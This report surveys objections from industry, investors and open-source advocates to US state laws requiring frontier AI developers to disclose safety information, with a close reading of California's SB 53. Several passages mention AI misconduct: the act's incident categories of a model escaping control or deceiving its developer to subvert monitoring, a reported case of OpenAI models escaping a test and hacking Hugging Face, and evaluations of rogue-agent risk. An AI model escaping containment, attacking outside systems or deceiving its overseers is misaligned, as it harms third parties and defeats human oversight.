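# Objections from industry, open-source advocates and accelerationists to mandatory disclosure by frontier AI developers

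## What the disclosure laws require and who opposes them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require the developers of these models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, covers the laws in all three states. Such laws are disclosure mandates, which require developers to reveal certain information but leave them largely free to build what they like.

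Venture investors, trade associations, advocates of open-source AI and accelerationists have tried to stop these laws, trim them or replace them with a federal one. Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good in itself, or the best protection against harm. California's law, Senate Bill 53, came first, and much of the argument has been about it. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the law to matter across the United States and abroad.

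### Why anyone wants mandatory disclosure

The case for mandatory disclosure rests on developers knowing more about their models than outsiders do. A developer tests its models in private, chooses which results to publish, and can use a model inside the company without ever releasing it. In June 2025, experts whom California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had asked for advice on frontier models wrote that the labs "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". They compared the labs to the tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the September analysis legislators had when they considered the bill, relies on both points.

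Models that a company keeps internal make the imbalance worse. Reports published with a release don't cover them, and the committee's analyst noted that the most serious risks may emerge well before release. If a company's internal model became far better than any public one at finding software flaws or doing AI research, the company could build a large lead over its rivals and governments before anyone outside knew about it.

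Developers already publish much of this voluntarily. Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 would formalize what it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft were already doing, and argued that the bill should pass because competition would otherwise push labs to cut back on safety and disclosure. Alex Bores, the New York assembly member behind the state's RAISE Act, thought labs had already begun cutting back. He said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that companies had made commitments to the White House in 2023 and then released models without public safety documents.

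Skeptics answer that the evidence of catastrophic risk is too thin to justify legislation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (July 2025), an earlier analysis under the same title, addressed that objection by citing the International AI Safety Report, which described the dilemma that early rules may prove useless while late ones may come after the damage. Disclosure is a fairly undemanding response to this dilemma, since it produces evidence without stopping anyone from building. The strength of that reply depends on what information the statute requires developers to give.

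### SB 53, duty by duty

In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required audited safety protocols, barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and penalized developers up to 10 percent of a model's training compute cost (30 percent for repeat offenses) if the model caused death, injury or property damage. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then convened the experts whose report SB 53 draws on.

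Newsom approved the new bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on September 29, 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward that total. It places heavier duties on any "large frontier developer", meaning one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators meant these thresholds to spare smaller companies.

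Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
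- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Discrimination, job losses and copyright disputes lie outside the definition.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework", and failing to follow it is a violation. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters). The act does not specify the thresholds or how strong the mitigations must be, so a developer may write a framework that is easy to meet. Because developers are bound by what they publish, the act to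 some degree rewards vague promises. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Those below the revenue threshold need only give their website, a contact channel, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under their frameworks. Developers can use the "system cards" they already issue with new models if these contain the required information. They may redact trade secrets, and large developers must send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use.

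Every frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The act counts four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
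- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- a model's deception of its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

This is a high bar. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the act did not cover the hack. This is probably because, under the act's definitions, a hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage can qualify only under the deception clause.

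The whistleblower rules bar a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior. The rules also prohibit contracts that forbid such reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report. But the term "covered employee" includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law, and the act does not protect outside testers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

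The penalty depends on the violation's severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company above the revenue threshold, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that clause.

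### Who took which position

The committee's September analysis lists positions as of September 11, 2025, and cautions that some groups might not have updated theirs to reflect amendments printed the week before.

| Position on SB 53 | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Support | Anthropic; the sponsors Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action; labor unions, the University of California and several dozen civil-society and AI safety groups |
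| Oppose unless amended | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Computer and Communications Industry Association, Insights Association |
| Oppose | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Business Software Association, Consumer Technology Association, Los Angeles County Business Federation |

Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI are among the best-known objectors to AI regulation, but none of them appears on these lists. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed. But in August 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI said that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

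The objectors differ in what they would accept. Some want no mandate, or at least have accepted none of those proposed. One of these is the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, which opposed SB 53 outright and then urged New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to veto the RAISE Act, writing that the bill "lacks a clear policy rationale, a concrete benefit to public welfare". NetChoice, another trade group, also asked for a veto.

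Others would accept a narrower mandate. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association wrote jointly to Wiener, thanking him for earlier changes and asking for more: stronger protection for trade secrets, no whistleblower rules specific to one industry, a flexible incident deadline, and 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They called a $1 million penalty excessive for "a possible paperwork error". They also wanted the law to reach further in one respect, arguing that coverage should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, since a small company can build a dangerous model.

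The remaining objectors want a federal rule and no state ones. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), campaigns for a single national framework that would override state laws. Not everyone who prefers federal rules is an objector. Anthropic told the committee that it would also prefer Congress to act, and Bores has said the same, but they disagree with Leading the Future about whether states should legislate in the meantime.

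Those who asked for a narrower law got much of what they wanted. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of SB 53 to industry lobbying, and the committee's analyst wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Comparing the two committee analyses with the final text shows how much it changed.

| Provision | Drafts of summer 2025 | Act as signed |
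|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue line | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle safety-incident risk |
| Assessments of internally used models | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if death or injury results |
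| Deaths or serious injuries in a "catastrophic" risk | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change made the law stricter.

### Lobbying and election money

Opponents of New York's RAISE Act, which the state later enacted, appealed to voters as well as legislators. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025, according to state records that Transformer examined. One firm promised "grassroots mobilization" through petitions, social media and community outreach. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google advertisements on RAISE cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than 6 million times, and some of its Facebook advertisements supplied a form letter to the governor. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's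 sponsor in the state senate, said he had not seen lobbying that intense since a fight with social media companies two years earlier. Bores complained that venture capital groups had declined to comment on his drafts and then paid to kill the bill.

Those sums are small compared with the election money. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in an online tracker of political spending, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and a combined $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. By its count, the super PACs have raised $80.8 million for the 2026 elections and spent $37.6 million across 50 races. Leading the Future gives a higher figure, $125 million raised in the second half of 2025 alone, because it includes affiliated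 nonprofit groups (NOTUS, 2026). One of those nonprofits, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot check the full total.

The largest single item was $8.2 million to defeat Bores, who ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $19 million from all the super PACs that favor AI safety rules.

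Bores lost the June 23 primary to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who took 39 percent of the vote. The result should not be attributed to the industry's spending against Bores, since observers had expected Lasher to win and the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had supported him with $10 million. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he told both AI camps that he would not take his cues from them. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians" that anyone who leads on AI regulation without the industry's input should expect to become a target.

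Both networks grew cautious after the primary. Shortly before the November election, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers attributed the retreat to public anger over data centers and jobs. Leading the Future spent heavily on only one competitive race, putting $4.8 million behind the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate election, and she lost. Stan reported that the network finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

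## Trade secrets and compelled speech

Objectors base their constitutional case against disclosure mandates mainly on the Fifth and First Amendments. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without just compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech from people and companies.

### How publication can destroy a trade secret

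A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unlike a patent, it loses its legal protection once it is published. If a law made a developer publish the mix of data behind its best model, rivals could copy the mix, foreign governments could read about it, and the developer would have nothing left to protect in court. The government would have destroyed something valuable without compensating the developer.

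Whether a court would consider mandatory disclosure a taking depends on what the company could reasonably expect. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that courts look at the law in force when the company developed the information. A company that builds a model knowing it will have to disclose certain facts has a weaker claim than one forced by a new law to disclose existing secrets. The company must also show that the law requires it to disclose the secret itself, and that a vaguer description would not comply.

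xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is testing this argument against a different California law, Assembly Bill 2013. Since January 1, 2026, AB 2013 has required developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers the data's general sources, purpose and approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. xAI argues that forced publication is a taking in itself, and also that it upsets investments the company made in the expectation of secrecy.

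AB 2013 covers models released as far back as January 2022, which helps xAI's case. But OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries that Sokhansanj describes as general, OpenAI's particularly so. If California's Attorney General accepts these as sufficient, xAI would probably have to explain why its own summary must reveal more than its competitors' summaries.

Three trade associations raised similar objections to SB 53 in a joint letter to Wiener, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in its September analysis. They welcomed amendments that had reduced the detail in public documents, but called the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk unnecessary. They also feared that criminals or foreign adversaries would obtain the summaries, and wrote that "without ironclad safeguards" the requirements "could unintentionally make us less safe". They objected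 to having to justify redactions, and wanted an outright exemption for trade secrets and other confidential information.

The associations cited the governor's expert group in support. The passage they quoted recommends warning people who can fix a specific vulnerability before telling everyone else. That advice is about how to publish, but the summaries the associations objected to go to the state in confidence.

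### What SB 53 lets developers withhold

SB 53's redaction clause answers most of this objection. A developer may redact the documents it publishes under the act where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a safety valve that reduces the risk of a takings claim, but notes that they may undercut transparency.

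Information that goes to the state has further protection. The public cannot obtain incident reports or internal-use summaries under California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know and keep trade secrets out of its annual report on incidents. A thief could still steal a summary of a risk assessment, but it would be much less valuable than the model weights on the developer's own servers.

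The trade-secret objection is weak against SB 53 as enacted, but the concessions that weakened it also keep a good deal of information from the public. A late amendment made assessments of internally used models confidential, so the public may learn nothing about such a model until its release. The developer sends its own summary to a few state officials every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies.

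Even those officials may not find out how capable the model is. The summaries cover only catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. A model that doubled the speed of a company's research would not appear in them unless the developer had assessed the speed-up as a source of such risk.

SB 53 does not provide for routine checks on redactions. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. SB 53 only requires developers to keep them, so the Attorney General would presumably need to open an investigation to see one.

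### The redacted METR report

In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Although no law required it to, Anthropic gave METR data on its training methods and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the difference was probably due to AI's contribution to the research.

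METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the public its conclusions without much of the support for them. It states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

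Objectors to disclosure mandates can fairly cite this case. Anthropic supported SB 53 and invited METR in, so its redactions are hard to dismiss as hostility to transparency. If the company is right about what the evidence contains, publishing it would help other labs go faster, including any with worse safety practices, and people who worry about AI risk should also see that as a drawback of disclosure.

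But the published conclusions also corrected a misleading impression. In August, Anthropic's public risk report had said that AI was speeding up the company's research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less certain, giving a central estimate just under two and acknowledging that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

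The difference mattered for safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect that the threshold had been crossed.

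The case also shows that a company can disclose a report without publishing it. On December 4, 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted report, while accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity did not rule out a confidential copy, and asked for one by December 11. The trade-secret argument does not give a good reason to refuse that request, since a secret shared in confidence is still a secret. A confidential copy could leak, but that risk is much smaller than the risk from publication.

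METR's other work suggests that the conflict arises only with certain kinds of evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, although they worked only from the company's internal report.

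These few cases suggest that companies can publish a fair amount about whether their models misbehave. They guard the evidence of how quickly they are building better models, which is what an outsider would most need to detect a secret lead.

### Compelled speech and the Bonta cases

The First Amendment objection doesn't depend on secrecy. A company can object to making a statement even if the statement would be useless to its rivals. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out the three standards that courts use for such laws, two of which take their names from Supreme Court cases:

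- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive.
- *Central Hudson* applies to commercial speech, which is roughly speech about a product or transaction. The government's interest must be substantial, and the law must directly advance it without being more extensive than necessary.
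- *Zauderer* applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They need only be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws that qualify for this test survive it.

The outcome of a case can therefore depend on how the judge classifies the disclosure. Courts used to review most factual disclosures by businesses under *Zauderer*. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is a controversial subject. Companies have since argued that many other subjects are controversial, often before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

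In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses report the risks their products posed to children and the steps they took to reduce them. The court reasoned that the requirement made companies "opine on" potentially harmful content, so the reports were not commercial speech and strict scrutiny applied.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report twice a year on how they moderated content such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges applied strict scrutiny, but suggested that a state could require a company to disclose the moderation policies it already had.

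Writing for Andreessen Horowitz in *AI Model Facts*, Perault applies these rulings to AI. Perault argues that requiring developers to hypothesize about future safety risks forces them to make a subjective and onerous assessment and "express a view" on a disputed subject. Perault also reads *NetChoice* as applying to disclosures that only the government sees. If that reading is right, SB 53's internal-use summaries could be challenged even though they are confidential.

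In a16z's panel discussion *AI and the First Amendment*, the appellate lawyer Allon Kedem said that the social media laws change a company's message when they require it to describe its policies in terms the government has chosen.

The comparison with social media is loose, though. The laws challenged in the Bonta cases required companies to characterize other people's speech as harmful, which raises a worry about censorship. Whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is a different sort of question, because a developer can at least test for it and report the results. SB 53 also lets developers set their own risk thresholds and describe them in their own words, which answers much of Kedem's objection.

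The rulings on product warnings may be a bigger problem for SB 53, because experts disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule requiring phone retailers to warn customers about radiation, despite some scientific disagreement about the danger. But Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have since struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disputed the risk.

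California could reply that those warnings made sellers repeat a conclusion they rejected, whereas SB 53 lets developers reach their own. A developer that thinks its model is safe may say so if the statement is reasonable and made in good faith.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

xAI's suit against AB 2013 also includes a speech claim, which makes it an early test of how courts will treat AI disclosure mandates. xAI argued that the law dictates the content of its speech, and that legislators were really after bias in training data, a politically controversial subject. It also wanted the court to confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent consumer deception.

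On March 4, 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models on the market. The language about bias came from a supporter's testimony, and nothing in the statute requires a developer to discuss bias.

But Bernal did not review California's law under the lenient *Zauderer* test. He was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he noted that the Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* only in cases about misleading advertising, so he applied *Central Hudson*. He said it was too early to tell whether the law required more than necessary, and cautioned that xAI might still have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

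xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case was still pending on June 22, 2026. If the appeals court adopted xAI's narrow reading of *Zauderer*, the damage would extend well past AI, because financial, environmental and health regulations rely on similar disclosures. Judges may hesitate for that reason. The Supreme Court recently declined to revisit the doctrine in a dispute over graphic cigarette warnings.

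### Which of SB 53's duties are most exposed

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require developers to disclose facts rather than judgments, and to tie those facts to a product where possible. Applying this advice to SB 53 gives roughly the following ranking.

| Duty | What the developer has to state | Exposure to a speech challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Facts about a released model, such as its release date, languages and restrictions on use | Low |
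| Account of outside evaluators' involvement | Facts about the developer's conduct | Low |
| Incident report | Mostly facts, plus the reasons the event qualifies | Fairly low |
| Safety framework | The developer's own policies, on topics the state chose | Moderate |
| Public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Judgments that rest partly on test results | High |
| Confidential summary of internal-use risk | Judgments about a model that may not be on sale | Highest |

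Under *X Corp.*, the safety framework requirement falls between the disclosures that are easiest and hardest to challenge as compelled speech. The court was willing to let states require companies to disclose existing policies, and several large labs had published frameworks before SB 53 passed. A developer without a framework would have a stronger case, because the act would force it to form and publish views on catastrophic risk.

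Bernal's reason for treating AB 2013 as a regulation of commercial speech hardly applies to the confidential summaries. Customers cannot buy a model that stays inside the company, and they would never see the summary. So the amendment that eased the trade-secret objection may have strengthened the speech objection, and California might have to satisfy strict scrutiny. Its best argument would be that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest and that a confidential summary is about the least a state could require.

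The two duties most vulnerable to legal challenge are disclosing risk assessment results to the public and reporting regularly to the state on internal models. If a court struck down only those two, developers would still have to publish frameworks and report incidents.

### The "AI Model Facts" alternative

Andreessen Horowitz accepts one kind of disclosure mandate. Perault proposes that the developer of a base model publish a short fact sheet with each release and update it after learning of a material change or error. He suggests six items for the sheet, all meant to help users choose a model. Start-ups that fine-tune someone else's model would not have to provide the same information.

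| Item | What a user learns | Could it reveal a dangerous or undisclosed capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cutoff date | Whether the model is likely to know about recent events | No |
| Release date | Whether the model is the developer's latest | No |
| Supported languages | Which languages are likely to work well | No |
| Company headquarters | Which country the developer is based in | No |
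| Links to terms of service | Which rules apply to the product | No; a ban on a use doesn't show whether the model is capable of it |
| Scores on standard benchmarks | How the model compares with others | Possibly, but only for a released model |

Only the benchmarks on Perault's sheet come close to measuring dangerous capabilities. A very high score on a programming test might suggest that a model is also good at finding software flaws. But Perault calls it "conceivable" that the sheet would require benchmarks, and would include only those that are well established, uncontroversial and easy to produce. Tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon or evade its developer's control would probably not meet those conditions.

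A greater limitation is that a developer would have to provide the sheet only when releasing a model, so it would not cover unreleased models used internally. The requirement would not have made Anthropic disclose any of METR's findings.

SB 53 already requires frontier developers below its revenue threshold to disclose much the same product information as Perault's proposed sheet. The sheet would add a few items, drop a few others, and apply to base-model developers of any size. But for the largest companies, it would replace SB 53's risk summaries with basic product information.

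Perault would leave further disclosure to competition, and cites Anthropic's voluntary safety framework as an example of what companies publish without a mandate. Competition may well produce better information about the products companies sell, but it gives them much less reason to disclose a powerful model they are keeping for themselves.

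## Costs to start-ups, open-source developers and innovation

Objectors also argue that disclosure mandates cost too much and that these costs hurt small companies most. Andreessen Horowitz calls start-ups "Little Tech" to distinguish them from large technology firms.

Perault argues that if the state can fine a company for an inaccurate or incomplete disclosure, the company has to pay people to collect the information, check it and review it for legal problems. Much of that work is the same for a company of 20 people as for one of 20,000, so the small company pays more per dollar of revenue. Over time, Perault argues, start-ups fall behind and a few large firms dominate the market.

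In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at the firm, worried about start-ups that may have seven employees, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. To write an impact report, such a company would need to hire someone or pay an outside firm, and it would lose time to its competitors. Some start-ups might stay out of a regulated market altogether.

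Suppose that compliance costs $1 million a year, whatever the company's size.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% |
| $100 million | 1% |
| $500 million | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | 0.01% |

The $1 million is only an illustration, and Perault gives no figure for what disclosure costs. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), a trade group, told Governor Newsom that a different California bill, on automated decisions in the workplace, could cost up to $1 billion across the state, but gave no estimate for SB 53.

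### Which companies pay under SB 53

The arithmetic is right, but SB 53 exempts most of the companies that it worries about. The text in AGORA sorts developers as follows.

| Company | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model with modest computing power | None |
| Developer that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations | None, whatever its revenue |
| Developer above 10^26 operations, with revenue of $500 million or less | Basic transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower rules |
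| Developer above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | All of these, plus a safety framework, risk summaries and civil penalties |

A start-up could face costs only in the case shown in the third row, and few start-ups train models on that scale. Appenzeller says that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about four quadrillion operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take 10,000 chips a month. A company that can pay for that much computing can also afford to publish a page giving its model's release date and languages.

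In the fourth row, our hypothetical $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of revenue. The act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith also weakens Perault's point about penalties.

The cost argument is stronger against bills that require audits or impact assessments from companies of every size. Against SB 53, objectors would need to show that the duties on the largest developers are expensive enough to slow them down. California's reports won't provide that evidence soon, because the first annual summary of anonymized information about safety incidents is not due until January 2027 and does not have to cover costs.

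### Thresholds that catch too many developers, or too few

Appenzeller objects to any limit based on computing power because chips keep getting faster. "If you pass a law today with any number, it's just a time bomb", he said. By his figures, AI chips became about a thousand times faster in ten years. A single H100 would need roughly 790 years to perform 10^26 operations. After another thousandfold improvement, one chip could do it in under ten months, and a law written for large laboratories would start to apply to hobbyists.

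Appenzeller also points out that many start-ups build on open models, and asks whether they must count the original developer's computing as well as their own. SB 53 counts both when deciding whether a model is a frontier model, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold of 10^26 operations. A start-up that uses 10^23 operations to adapt a model that took 3 × 10^26 to train has used a thousandth of the threshold, so it seems to have no obligations under the act. The act is less clear about computing used to generate training data with another model, which Appenzeller also raises.

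So far, the threshold has instead been too high to cover some frontier models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's computing, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

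*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays McCandlish's clarification that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 counts. A commenter there guessed that Anthropic's largest models still exceed the threshold. If so, Anthropic remains a large frontier developer, but SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models above the threshold. It encourages developers to report incidents involving other models but does not require it. Anthropic could therefore have released some of the year's most capable models without having to publish a transparency report on them.

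McCandlish said that reliance on this threshold had also left the Hugging Face hack uncovered, though the act's narrow definition of an incident would probably have excluded it anyway. He is right, however, that a fixed threshold misses more and more capable models as training methods improve. In October 2025, the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) was already citing a forecast that only about ten models would meet or exceed the threshold by 2026.

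Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the limit to 10^25. This would reach more start-ups, though those with less than $500 million in revenue would still have only the basic duties. That seems a reasonable trade-off, as long as someone keeps reviewing the limit. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them.

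The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. At present they mostly can't, since labs keep their training figures secret.

Andreessen Horowitz prefers a revenue test, because revenue shows that a product has reached the market and that the company can probably afford a lawyer. Even so, Appenzeller and Perault worry about SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. They cite a company with few employees that reached an annual run rate of $500 million in about 15 months, and say SB 53 would put it in the same category as Google.

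That example doesn't quite work, because a run rate projects current sales over a year, while SB 53 uses actual revenue from the previous calendar year. If the company's sales had grown steadily from zero, it would have taken in only about $310 million over the 15 months. It would also have to train a model above the compute threshold before the act applied.

A revenue test can also miss a powerful lab that has no revenue. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, which is thought to be training large models without generating any. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have covered such labs if they had spent more than $100 million on training. Appenzeller objects to that test too, because a start-up that builds on an open model often cannot find out how much the original training cost.

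### Open-weight developers

A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, block some of them, or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these options, because anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. If the law held the original developer responsible for every copy, the safest course would be not to release the weights.

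Appenzeller thinks this fear has already slowed open-source work in the United States, while in some areas the best open models come from China.

SB 53 gives developers who publish their weights little reason to fear being held responsible for copies they no longer control. It treats publishing the weights as a release, so the transparency report is due once, at that point. The section on securing weights applies only to unreleased ones. Developers don't have to track copies, because the deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day they discover it. The civil penalties cover failing to publish or report, making misleading statements, and breaking the developer's own framework, but not what other people do with the model.

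The act does not specify whether the original developer of a published model must report a disaster caused by a version that someone else modified. California could settle this with a sentence of guidance.

The 2025 version of the RAISE Act posed a greater threat to open developers, because it would have barred them from releasing a model that their own tests showed to pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Unlike a company that sells access, an open developer cannot release a model cautiously and later withdraw it, so it has to judge the risk correctly before release.

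Many open-source advocates favor transparency. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023) called for openness, transparency and broad access as ways to reduce harm from AI. Perault says that open-source developers often disclose more than their closed competitors, and would keep that disclosure voluntary.

He is partly right, because outsiders can run their own tests on an open model without trusting its developer. But they cannot work out the model's training history from its weights, as Appenzeller complained when explaining why start-ups struggle with cost thresholds. A rule requiring the original developer to state how much computing power it had used would solve that problem for start-ups, but SB 53 contains no such rule.

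### Meta's position

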